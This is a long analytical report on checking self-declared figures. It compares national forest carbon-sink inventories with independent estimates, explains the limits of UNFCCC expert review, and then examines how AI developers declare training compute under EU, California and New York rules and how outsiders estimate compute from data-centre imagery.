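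They attribute most of the remainder to different forest types and removal factors. The satellite model uses IPCC defaults for old forests, whereas Brazil uses national factors that draw on field measurements. The inventory's sink in the table averages 1.3 tonnes per hectare over Brazil's 235 million hectares of managed forest, and the satellite model's averages 2.8, so both easily pass the plausibility test.

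Brazil's factors are probably the better ones for Brazilian forests. But the inventory that Heinrich and colleagues examined also counted no uptake in secondary forest that remained secondary forest throughout, which would make its sink too small. The bookkeeping models put the sink at less than half of the inventory's figure. Since one independent estimate implies a larger sink than Brazil declared and the other a smaller one, an analyst can't simply conclude from the independent evidence that Brazil's figure is wrong.

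Nigeria's inventory is difficult to interpret. It puts every land-use flux, including deforestation and logging, under forest that remains forest. Researchers at the JRC used an older Nigerian report to move 30 million tonnes to deforestation. That still left a forest source of 250 million tonnes, whereas both models find a small sink. Nigeria says it includes forest growth but does not give the amount. Melo and colleagues conclude that a proper comparison would need help from the inventory's compilers.

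Outside analysts are thus partly responsible for the split between forest and deforestation in Nigeria's "declared" figures. Francesco Tubiello, who co-authored the 2022 compilation, raised a related concern in a *Review of LULUCF Data Hub* (2026), calling it "somewhat misleading" to present the compiled dataset as national inventory data.

China shows why two matching independent estimates may be weaker evidence than they appear. Its inventory has a sink of 710 million tonnes for forests and deforestation together, while the bookkeeping models give 500 million and the satellite model 490 million. Both results suggest that China overstates its sink by about 200 million tonnes, but they conflict on the reason. The bookkeeping models have nearly the same forest sink as the inventory, but they also include 180 million tonnes of deforestation emissions. The satellite model shows almost no deforestation,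 and its total is smaller because its forest sink is smaller.

Reported figures can also differ from independent estimates where the data are good. The United States counts nearly all its forest as managed, so the boundary between managed and unmanaged land can hardly explain why its reported sink is 210 to 240 million tonnes larger than the estimates. Melo and colleagues say they cannot immediately explain the difference. In the European Union, the inventories show the smallest sink, at 410 million tonnes, compared with 520 million in the bookkeeping models and 680 million in the satellite model.

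### The Washington Post investigation

In November 2021, during the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the Washington Post published an investigation comparing 196 countries' emissions reports with independent estimates. According to Grist, the investigation found a gap of 8.5 to 13.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. At least 59% of the gap came from the way countries count emissions from land, and the rest from under-reported methane and fluorinated gases. A UN spokesperson blamed differences in reporting formats, scope and timeliness.

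Many countries had no recent figures, so the reporters built their own global dataset and, as Columbia Journalism Review describes, used statistical models to fill the gaps. Their total for land use in 2019, excluding the Central African Republic, was a declared net sink of 3.6 billion tonnes. Grassi and colleagues put the declared sink at 1.9 billion tonnes for the same year.

Most of the difference comes from the choice of documents. For developing countries, the Post used only national communications and biennial update reports, the two regular kinds of climate report at the time. Grassi and colleagues also used climate pledges and submissions for forest-protection payments where these were clearly newer. When they applied the Post's criteria to their own data, they got 3.3 billion tonnes. Newer data and slightly different ways of filling gaps account for the remaining difference of 0.3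 billion tonnes.

If the Post had used the lower figure and changed nothing else, its overall gap would have been 1.7 billion tonnes smaller. But the newer documents are not obviously a better record of what countries claim, because documents written to obtain payments for reducing deforestation tend to focus on emissions and may leave out some of the uptake.

Much of the land-use part of the gap probably arose because countries followed the managed land rule, not because their reporting was faulty. Even at the low end, this part is about 5 billion tonnes (59% of 8.5 billion), close to the 5.5 billion that climate scientists attributed mainly to differing definitions in the same year. This doesn't excuse the national errors that the Post found, but the global total greatly exaggerates them.

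The investigation had stronger evidence for its main example, Malaysia. The country claimed that its forests absorbed 243 million tons, enough to cancel 73% of its emissions (Common Dreams, 2021). The Post calculated that, for this to be true, Malaysia's trees would have to absorb carbon four times as fast as trees in similar Indonesian forests.

Zaini Ujang, the top official in Malaysia's environment ministry, rejected the criticism in an interview with The Edge Malaysia (2021). He said outside scientists could reproduce the figures but had struggled because the national forest inventory was in Malay. He also pointed out that UN experts had reviewed the report, and said the UNFCCC considered it "exemplary".

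Besides language, another obstacle was that the land-cover data behind Malaysia's inventory were not publicly available, as Heinrich and colleagues found two years later. Faizal Parish, director of the Malaysian environmental group Global Environment Centre, told The Edge Malaysia that the government relied on land-use data from the individual states. Those data showed no conversion of forest to farmland in the previous 10 to 20 years, and he thought this finding needed another look. Malaysia's first transparency report, submitted in 2024, still gave an average forest sink of about 240 million tonnes a year.

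## Expert review of national reports and its limits

A UNFCCC review team examined Malaysia's report in December 2025 and did not challenge the size of the forest sink. Seven months earlier, another team had examined Brazil's report under the same rules and concluded that it systematically overestimated removals on protected land.

### Brazil's report under review

Brazil submitted its first biennial transparency report on 13 December 2024. The UNFCCC secretariat then picked a review team from a roster of experts nominated by governments. The team's seven experts, from Argentina, Benin, Japan, Mozambique, Norway, San Marino and Uruguay, met in Bonn from 5 to 9 May 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2026).

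This was a centralised review, in which the experts gather in one place. In a desk review, each expert works from their own country, and in an in-country review, the experts spend the week with the officials who compiled the report. A country's first report normally gets an in-country review, but developing countries that need flexibility can choose a centralised one. A UNFCCC list shows 65 in-country and 17 centralised reviews by 19 May 2026. Teams travelled to Andorra and Liechtenstein, while Brazil, China and Indonesia, which have some of the largest land-use figures in the world, had their reviews in Bonn.

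During the review, the team sends questions and officials reply with explanations, documents or corrections. Brazil's science ministry, for example, sent a corrected table of equations. The team then drafts a review report and the government comments on the draft. The UNFCCC published the final review report for Brazil on 12 January 2026, 13 months after Brazil submitted its own report. In the last stage, other countries can send the government written questions and discuss its progress in a session at the UN climate talks.

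### What reviewers may judge

*The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a presentation by PATPA, a partnership that helps countries with their reporting, lists the reviewers' tasks. Reviewers check whether a country's information follows the reporting rules, consider its progress towards its climate target and any support it gives to other countries, and identify areas for improvement. They also help developing countries work out where they need training or money.

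The rules forbid reviewers from making political judgements or assessing whether a country's target, policies or financial support are adequate. When a developing country claims flexibility, reviewers can check that it has named the provision, explained what capacity it lacks and given a date for improvement, but they cannot question whether it lacks that capacity.

The principle behind these limits, set out in a UNFCCC draft of the rules, is that reviewers should work in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner" that respects national sovereignty. In practice, "facilitative" means reviewers phrase their criticism as advice for the next report. "Non-intrusive" means they work from what the government submits or agrees to provide. They can ask for a dataset, but they cannot compel a ministry to hand it over, and they cannot take their own forest measurements.

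The reviewers' conclusions about targets are correspondingly mild. Brazil's net emissions in 2022 were 2,039 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, 54% above the level it had promised for 2025. Its reviewers reported that gap and concluded that there were not yet enough data to assess Brazil's progress adequately. Malaysia's reviewers concluded the same about Malaysia.

### Twenty-four findings on Brazil's land

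A UNFCCC addendum contains the detailed findings, including 24 on land use. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and areas | 7 | No new national land-use map since 2016; maps miss patches under 6.25 hectares, although Brazil counts forest from 0.5 hectares |
| Forest growth, logging and fire | 6 | No fire emissions except on cleared land; plantation growth counted only until the first harvest |
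| Soils, crops and settlements | 5 | All soil carbon assumed lost when land becomes a settlement; no carbon changes on land that stays cropland |
| Calculations and reporting tables | 6 | No areas in most of the tables; too little information for reviewers to assess the stated uncertainty |

Some of these affect only presentation, but others affect the totals. Brazil had no map after 2016, so it repeated its 2016 values for removals, and for emissions from biomass and soil, in every year from 2017 to 2022. As with China's interpolated years, there is no real figure for that period to check against an outside estimate.

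The most serious finding concerns conservation areas and Indigenous lands. Brazil applied constant growth rates there, taken from a small number of studies in undisturbed places, and subtracted nothing for forest fires. The reviewers therefore concluded that it had overestimated net removals. They could tell this from the description of the method, without an outside estimate, but they could not tell from it how many tonnes were involved.

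The finding is some evidence for the bookkeeping models' smaller estimate of the forest sink, though Brazil's inventory omits regrowth, which would bias its own estimate of the sink downward.

Brazil's estimate for selectively logged forest relied on a single study that combined satellite images with a model of how carbon recovers after logging. The reviewers recommended checking these satellite-based results against national data, particularly harvest statistics.

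### Eight findings on Malaysia's

Malaysia submitted its report on 31 December 2024. Seven reviewers visited Putrajaya, the administrative capital, from 1 to 5 December 2025. The UNFCCC's report on Malaysia (2026) repeats the country's figures for CO2 removals without questioning them. The figures rise from 200 million tonnes in 2005 to 222 million in 2021.

The eight land-use findings, in a separate UNFCCC addendum, are these:

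- The country's total land area changes from year to year in the tables.
- Some categories have areas in the report but no emissions in the tables.
- Malaysia assumes no change in dead wood and litter on land that becomes forest.
- The tables show no changes in mineral soil carbon after land is converted.
- Malaysia uses tier 1 methods for some carbon pools in its most important categories.
- The sources of the forest growth factors are incomplete.
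- The report doesn't explain how it treats growth and replanting of crops such as oil palm.
- Harvested wood products are missing.

The finding on growth factors comes closest to the problem with Malaysia's sink, which implies implausibly fast forest growth. Malaysia had cited its national forest inventory and other documents for these factors. The reviewers could not always find the factors in the documents they received or confirm that Malaysia had applied them correctly. They recommended that Malaysia give exact references and state the factor for each type of forest, but they did not say that any factor was too high.

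The finding on missing emissions is relevant to deforestation because one of the categories is land converted to cropland. The reviewers recommended filling in the tables, but in the published finding they did not ask whether any of that land had been forest.

### Whether reviewers may use outside estimates

Neither review cites a satellite or model estimate of the country's land-use emissions. The reviewers of Brazil's report mentioned satellite data on burned areas from the country's space research institute, but as data Brazil could use in its next inventory.

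The rules don't seem to settle whether reviewers may use independent estimates. The inventory part of the UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026), issued in February, covers only two problems, the use of tier 1 methods for important categories and nitrous oxide from wastewater. It neither allows nor forbids comparisons with satellite or model estimates. The UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), which experienced reviewers agreed on in May, describe the check against the rules as covering only the information that the country has reported.

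We infer from the texts that reviewers probably may use an outside estimate to decide what to ask, but may not base a finding on it alone. A country can report a carbon sink three times as large as a model's estimate without breaking any rule, but it must document its growth rates, so a reviewer who noticed the mismatch could ask about those.

Reviewers already compare some national figures with outside ones. The team reviewing Malaysia's report compared several of the country's factors for energy and industry with the IPCC's default values, and questioned those that differed. Reviewers would not need new powers to do the same for tree growth.

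Reviewers can also tell the country to compare its estimates with independent data itself, since the IPCC guidelines call for verification. Brazil's reviewers recommended checking removals on protected land against independent datasets, and encouraged a similar check for soils. Their example of an independent dataset was Brazil's national forest inventory, which is independent of the growth rates Brazil had used but still comes from the government.

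### What can follow a finding

Reviewers generally make a recommendation when a report falls short of a firm requirement and an encouragement when the requirement is softer. Both apply to the next report, and the disputed figure stays in the current one. Governments can add the requested work to an improvement plan. Brazil's plan already included work on a method for estimating emissions from forest fires before the review, and the reviewers urged it to use available data until that method is ready.

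The Paris Agreement also has a compliance committee. According to WRI's *Technical Details*, the committee takes up a case on its own initiative if a country fails to submit a transparency report or doesn't take part in the multilateral session. But if a country submits a report with "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the rules, the committee may consider them only with that country's consent, so a government with an implausible inventory can refuse.

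Even with consent, the committee can do little more than hold a dialogue, help the country find support and recommend an action plan. A UNFCCC negotiating text describes the committee's function as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The text provides for decisions by consensus where possible, and otherwise by three quarters of the members present and voting.

There is no sign that the committee has used its power over inconsistencies. In May 2026, reviewers were still helping it identify criteria for which inconsistencies count as significant and persistent. Few could have qualified as persistent anyway, because most countries have had only one report reviewed under the new system.

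Questions from other governments may also put pressure on a country, but Malaysia's session suggests that this pressure is weak. The UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026) contains seven written questions from Japan, Australia and Canada. None concerned the forest sink or sustainable forest management, the largest emission reduction Malaysia claimed for 2021, at 22 million tonnes. The three governments sent their questions on 7 and 8 April, two months before the UNFCCC published the review, so they could not have drawn on the published findings.

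Japan asked what Malaysia had found useful or difficult about the review. The published answer instead discusses a carbon tax, and is identical to the answer to Japan's next question. Canada got a more useful answer when it asked how an indicator based on electricity savings could measure a switch to more efficient vehicles. Malaysia agreed that it couldn't and published a corrected table.

### Too few experts and too little money

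By 19 May 2026, expert teams had carried out 82 reviews: 3 in 2024, 47 in 2025 and 32 in 2026. At least 23 of the 105 parties that had reported by February 2025 were still waiting for review.

The findings take even longer to be published. Malaysia's came out more than 17 months after it submitted its report. For Maldives, the UNFCCC (2026) published the review in March 2026, eleven months after the team's visit. Malaysia has less than seven months to act on the recommendations, some of which require new data, before its second report is due. If it doesn't act in time, the same weaknesses could remain until its third report, due two years later.

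The GHG Management Institute (2019), which trains people in emissions accounting, anticipated some of these problems before the system started. It called for more reviewers who were available, motivated and financially supported, and for reports that arrive on time. Brazil's reviewers had to cover energy, industry, farming, land, waste and the climate target, and wrote that limited time had kept them from fully assessing the soil estimates. Because of the problems they had found with land use, they recommended that the next review take place in Brazil.

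Money limits the number of reviews too. The secretariat's plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depend on extra funding. In May 2026 it tried a joint review of four of the poorest countries, held in Kigali, and lead reviewers want it to repeat this. They also asked it to explore ways to assess land areas in the simplified checks of developed countries' inventories, and to test a few AI tools, if there is money.

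### A closer check where payments depend on the figures

Under a UN scheme called REDD+, developing countries can receive payments for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. A country first proposes a reference level, the yearly emissions against which it will measure its results. Suppose the correct level is 100 million tonnes and emissions fall to 80 million. The country can claim a reduction of 20 million. If it had set the level at 110 million, it could claim 30 million, so overstating the reference level by 10% would increase the claim by half.

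Experts therefore check these figures in two stages. A technical assessment examines the proposed reference level, and a later technical analysis examines the results the country reports. Brazil has had both. One report gives its assessed reference level and areas for future improvement (UNFCCC 2024), and two earlier reports analyse its results (both UNFCCC 2022). Nine of the 82 transparency reviews, including those of Indonesia, Colombia and Guyana, also included a REDD+ analysis.

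This process is stricter than ordinary review mainly because land-use specialists concentrate on a single figure, and the country can revise it during the assessment, before anyone pays for results based on it. In an ordinary review, a few people cover the whole economy, and any correction has to wait until the next report.

The reference level must also be consistent with the national inventory. This is a useful safeguard because the incentives can conflict. A country benefits from reporting high past forest emissions if it wants payments, but from reporting low ones if it wants to appear close to carbon neutral. However, assessors still work mostly with the country's own data, and the consistency test would not detect an error that appears in both the inventory and the reference level.

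### The dispute over non-intrusive review

Supporters of the current design see it as a way to build trust and capacity. C2ES (2025), a US climate policy organisation, calls the transparency system a critical lever for building mutual confidence. Nobody can force countries to supply the data, and a government that expected a public accusation might report less or not at all. The 24 findings on Brazil depended on Brazil describing its methods in enough detail for others to criticise them.

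Some governments also appear to be building the institutions they need for better reports. In Brazil, a government working group of ministries and outside experts has identified gaps in the country's inventory and proposed better methods for future ones. Malaysia's reviewers noted that the government had approved a national greenhouse gas centre, and an official from that centre has since presented the country's experience of the multilateral session (Aziz, in *Navigating the Enhanced Transparency Framework*). These examples fit the supporters' argument but don't show that review caused the changes.

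A completed review can make a number look more reliable than it is, because readers may assume that the experts tested the total when they mainly checked the methods and documentation. In 2021, Malaysia's government cited a UN review to defend its figure for the country's forest sink. Four years later, another review left a similar figure unchanged.

For Malaysia's climate target, the error may matter less than its size suggests. The target appears to count the change in the land sink since 2005 rather than the whole sink, so an overstatement of the same number of tonnes in 2005 and the later year would cancel out. The error matters more for the global total and for any claim that Malaysia is close to carbon neutral.

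Both sides seem right about different countries. Brazil's reviewers found a substantive bias without any power to compel, but they had a detailed description of the method. Where the documentation is poor, as with Malaysia's growth factors, reviewers may have to ask polite questions over several reporting rounds before they can find such a bias. A simple remedy would be to let reviewers publish a comparison with outside estimates next to the country's explanation, without ruling on which is right. That would keep the review non-punitive and make it harder to mistake a completed review for an endorsement.

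Malaysia's second report will be an early test of the gentler approach. If it gives the growth factor and area for each type of forest, as the reviewers recommended, anyone can multiply them and see how Malaysia calculated the 240 million tonnes.

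## What AI developers declare about training compute

Anyone can look up and dispute Malaysia's figure for its forest carbon sink. The nearest equivalent for training compute is a number that a developer sends to the European Commission, and neither is required to publish it. Laws in California and New York also use compute to determine which models they cover, but they don't require developers to state the amount.

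The table gives the duties as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Applies above | What the developer must state about compute | Recipient and timing | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | 10^25 FLOP | Its estimate and method | European Commission, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or being expected to | No duty to publish the figure |
| EU technical documentation | About 10^23 FLOP | Computing resources and energy used | The EU's AI Office, on request | No duty to publish the figure |
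| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Nothing | Report on the developer's website, no later than release | Yes, without a compute figure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Nothing | The same kind of report, plus a statement to the state's financial regulator every two years | Yes for the report, without a compute figure |

### The European notification

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should meet their EU duties. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding.

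A notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe any approximations used. Developers reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the run starts and to notify then if it will pass the threshold. The declared figure can therefore be a forecast, whereas a national inventory covers past years. A developer who expects to stay below the threshold must still monitor the total, because further training after release also counts.

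The technical documentation is probably the better record, since developers must keep it up to date throughout a model's life. It also covers many more models. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt, except for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced class. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has only recently started using its powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The Commission gives developers of models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

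Under Article 52 of the Act (reproduced by DATUREX GmbH, a German data-protection firm), the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection. The article doesn't require the list to include compute, and the list won't exactly match the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can add a model below that threshold if it considers the model equally capable, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold isn't among the most advanced.

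Some unreleased models fall under the Act too. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Under the guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it sells. A model that a developer used only for its own research would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. Someone searching for undeclared training runs could therefore find a very large one that the developer had no duty to declare.

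The 10^25 threshold may change. France and Germany have pushed to raise it, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. There has been no clear sign of a decision since.

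The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the two-week notification duty, as the European Commission's *Article 52* shows. A higher notification threshold would ease the burden on smaller developers but leave fewer declared figures to check.

### American thresholds without a declared figure

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power, which officials could have compared with developers' reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither state law requires similar reports from cluster owners.

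California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers who release one must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must add summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. None of these documents has to include a FLOP figure.

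New York's law is newer and not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as nearly a copy of California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a statement covering only their names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state office in charge can consider further reporting requirements, so it could presumably ask for compute later without a new law. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

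A developer who publishes a report because its model meets California's definition is in effect declaring that training took more than 10^26 operations. Readers can't tell whether it took 1.1 or 11 times that amount. An independent estimate could contradict this declaration only by falling below the threshold, which is unlikely to interest a regulator. An estimate is useful when it puts a model with no report well above 10^26.

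By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition. It must consider, among other factors, whether coverage is "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". It must also aim for definitions that are simple and that a developer can apply before training starts.

These aims all seem to favour a narrow count. An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate the compute used in the main training run, but there is less public information about later rounds of training, which the current definition includes. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight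 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### Two ways to calculate the figure

The EU guidelines describe two methods and let developers use either of them, or another. The first starts from the model. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, compute is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or parts of words into which software splits the text. The six comes from the arithmetic on each token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

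One of the guidelines' examples is an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP/s and U their average utilisation. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results. Another model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation:

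370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

At 35% utilisation, the result would be 4.6 × 10^23. The Commission had to guess this figure for utilisation because it had only a public description of the model, but a developer can measure utilisation from its own logs.

The two methods can disagree even when every input is correct. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. In the extreme case, this repeats the whole first pass, which raises the work from six to eight operations per parameter and token. A total from chip logs could therefore be a third higher than one from the model formula, unless the developer subtracts the repeated work, as the guidelines allow.

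The model formula also ignores the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the passage. According to the guidelines, developers can neglect this work if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the passage length in tokens. That condition looks like a mistake, because the paper the guidelines cite, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), compares passage length with the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Any modern language model passes the guidelines' test, since it has billions of parameters. By the paper's test, a model 10,000 values wide trained on passages of 120,000 tokens could need up to twice the compute the formula gives. Developers usually do most of their training on much shorter passages, so the error should normally be small.

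### A margin of 30%

Under the guidelines, developers may use any method whose result they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. Unlike the confidence intervals in land-use inventories, the 30% has no probability attached and rests on the developer's "best judgement".

The margin matters most near the threshold. A developer with an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify, even though the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 without exceeding the margin. The same doubt applies to every estimate from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. A developer in this range has an incentive to use whichever method gives the lower number, and could often do so without making a claim that anyone could prove false. For a model at 5 × 10^25, the margin doesn't affect whether the duties apply.

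### What counts as training

The EU guidelines give detailed counting rules. The California and New York laws have a single provision, which adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the original run. (Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the better ones.)

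| Choice | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Training after the main run | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Failed and exploratory experiments | Not counted if people only learned lessons from them | Not mentioned |
| Testing the finished model | Not counted | Not mentioned |
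| Sparse models | No separate formula | Not mentioned |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts the same | Precision not mentioned; integer operations count too |
| Building on existing model weights | Earlier training counted, with a separate rule for other companies' modifications | Original run counted |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | Not counted | Not mentioned |

The EU counts cumulative compute like this only for the 10^25 threshold. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the guidelines define training compute as only the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters. One model can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines, so an analyst would need to know which one the developer declared.

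Synthetic data can add a lot. Suppose a dense model with 500 billion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens of training text for a new model. Producing text takes only the first two of the six operations:

2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer that uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic text, a fifth of the EU threshold, must count all of it even if it keeps only a tenth of the text. But compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. Taken literally, the rule would let the developer remove the 2 × 10^24 FLOP from its total by publishing the data.

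Experiments can use a great deal of compute and still not count. The guidelines generally include compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but they exclude experiments that contributed only by teaching the researchers something. In the invented example of a developer and an analyst whose totals differed by half because of trial runs, the developer was probably right to leave the trials out. The state laws don't settle whether experiments count, but their wording covers the original run and later modifications, so a developer could reasonably exclude experiments there too.

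For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the choice of parameter count can decide whether a model is above the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the parameters in use and 6.0 × 10^25 with all of them. The first figure is almost certainly the right one, because the guidelines offer the formula only for dense models, and developers of other models should count the operations actually performed. An analyst who used all the parameters would overstate the model's compute by a factor of 18.

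Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each value. Many chips work about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The EU counts an operation as one FLOP in either case, so switching to 8 bits doesn't reduce the declared total. The hardware formula, however, has to use the peak speed for the precision of the run. For an 8-bit run, using the 16-bit peak with a utilisation rate measured against the 8-bit peak would roughly halve the estimate. The state laws also count integer operations, while the EU threshold covers only floating-point ones. This difference would matter if developers started doing much of their training in integer formats.

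Rules for building on someone else's model are the hardest to apply. Under the EU guidelines, a model's training compute includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that the developer starts from. But a company that modifies another's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

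Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, above the threshold. The first company didn't do the extra training, and the second used less than a third of the original amount, so it seems that neither has to notify the Commission. The first company would have had to notify it if it had done all the training itself. The Commission expects few modifications to reach one third of the original compute at present and describes the one-third rule as mainly forward-looking.

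The state laws count the original run towards a modified model's total, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the definition of a frontier model. It is therefore unclear whether a company that slightly adjusts another's frontier model is a frontier developer. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

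New York also dropped a rule on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The original law, as published by the New York State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model, whatever its own compute. Without that rule, a small but capable model can fall outside the law. The EU similarly leaves out the larger model's training compute when counting a distilled model's compute, but it includes the compute used to generate text with the larger model if that text isn't public. New York's original law also exempted models whose compute cost $100 million or less. Removing that test makes the law simpler and easier for outsiders to check, since computing prices are often confidential.

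### What developers publish voluntarily

Some developers published compute figures before any law required them to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 put the model's training compute at about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the training compute, model size and hardware, citing competition and safety. Since then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have generally not published total training compute for their flagship models.

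Meta disclosed more in 2024, when it stated that the main training run for its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It also reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives the same total, so readers could check the arithmetic but not the token count. The figure also leaves out the later training that the EU would include.

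Developers of downloadable models often publish the inputs needed to estimate training compute, even if they don't state a total. Moonshot, another Chinese company, reported that its Kimi K2 model of July 2025 uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which it released the following month. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, including later training but excluding earlier research and experiments. The EU guidelines drew a similar boundary seven months later.

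In the guidelines' examples, the Commission estimated the compute of eight small models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. It calculated six totals from parameters and tokens. It calculated the other two from chip-hours, for which it had to assume the chips' utilisation.

Disclosure seems to have shrunk. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they reveal about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies revealed least. The index's companies and criteria change from year to year, so part of the fall may not reflect changes in companies' behaviour, but it is consistent with OpenAI's record, since the company published training compute for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4.

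Public disclosure of training compute was already declining when the EU's notification duty began in August 2025. For flagship models, the Commission may now hold figures that outside analysts have never seen. They can compare their estimates with a developer's own figures mainly for downloadable models, which are usually not the largest.

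## Estimating compute from outside the data centre

A developer can keep a FLOP total private much more easily than it can hide a data centre. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Anyone who counts that equipment can estimate how many chips the building can run.

Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI, publishes such estimates for 99 sites. Together the sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to servers and networks, excluding cooling.

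### Eight buildings in Abilene

One of these sites is a campus in Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe operates the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* and its entry for the campus, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, show how analysts estimate FLOP/s from photographs.

Abilene was easy to find because it was already in an older database of chip clusters. Analysts learn of other sites from news reports, company announcements and social media. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when a search for a Meta data centre in Ohio also turned up sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Warehouses can look similar to data centres from above, but they don't have the same combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

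The analysts then count the cooling equipment. At Abilene, images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which are air-cooled chillers. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the heat that each unit can remove:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

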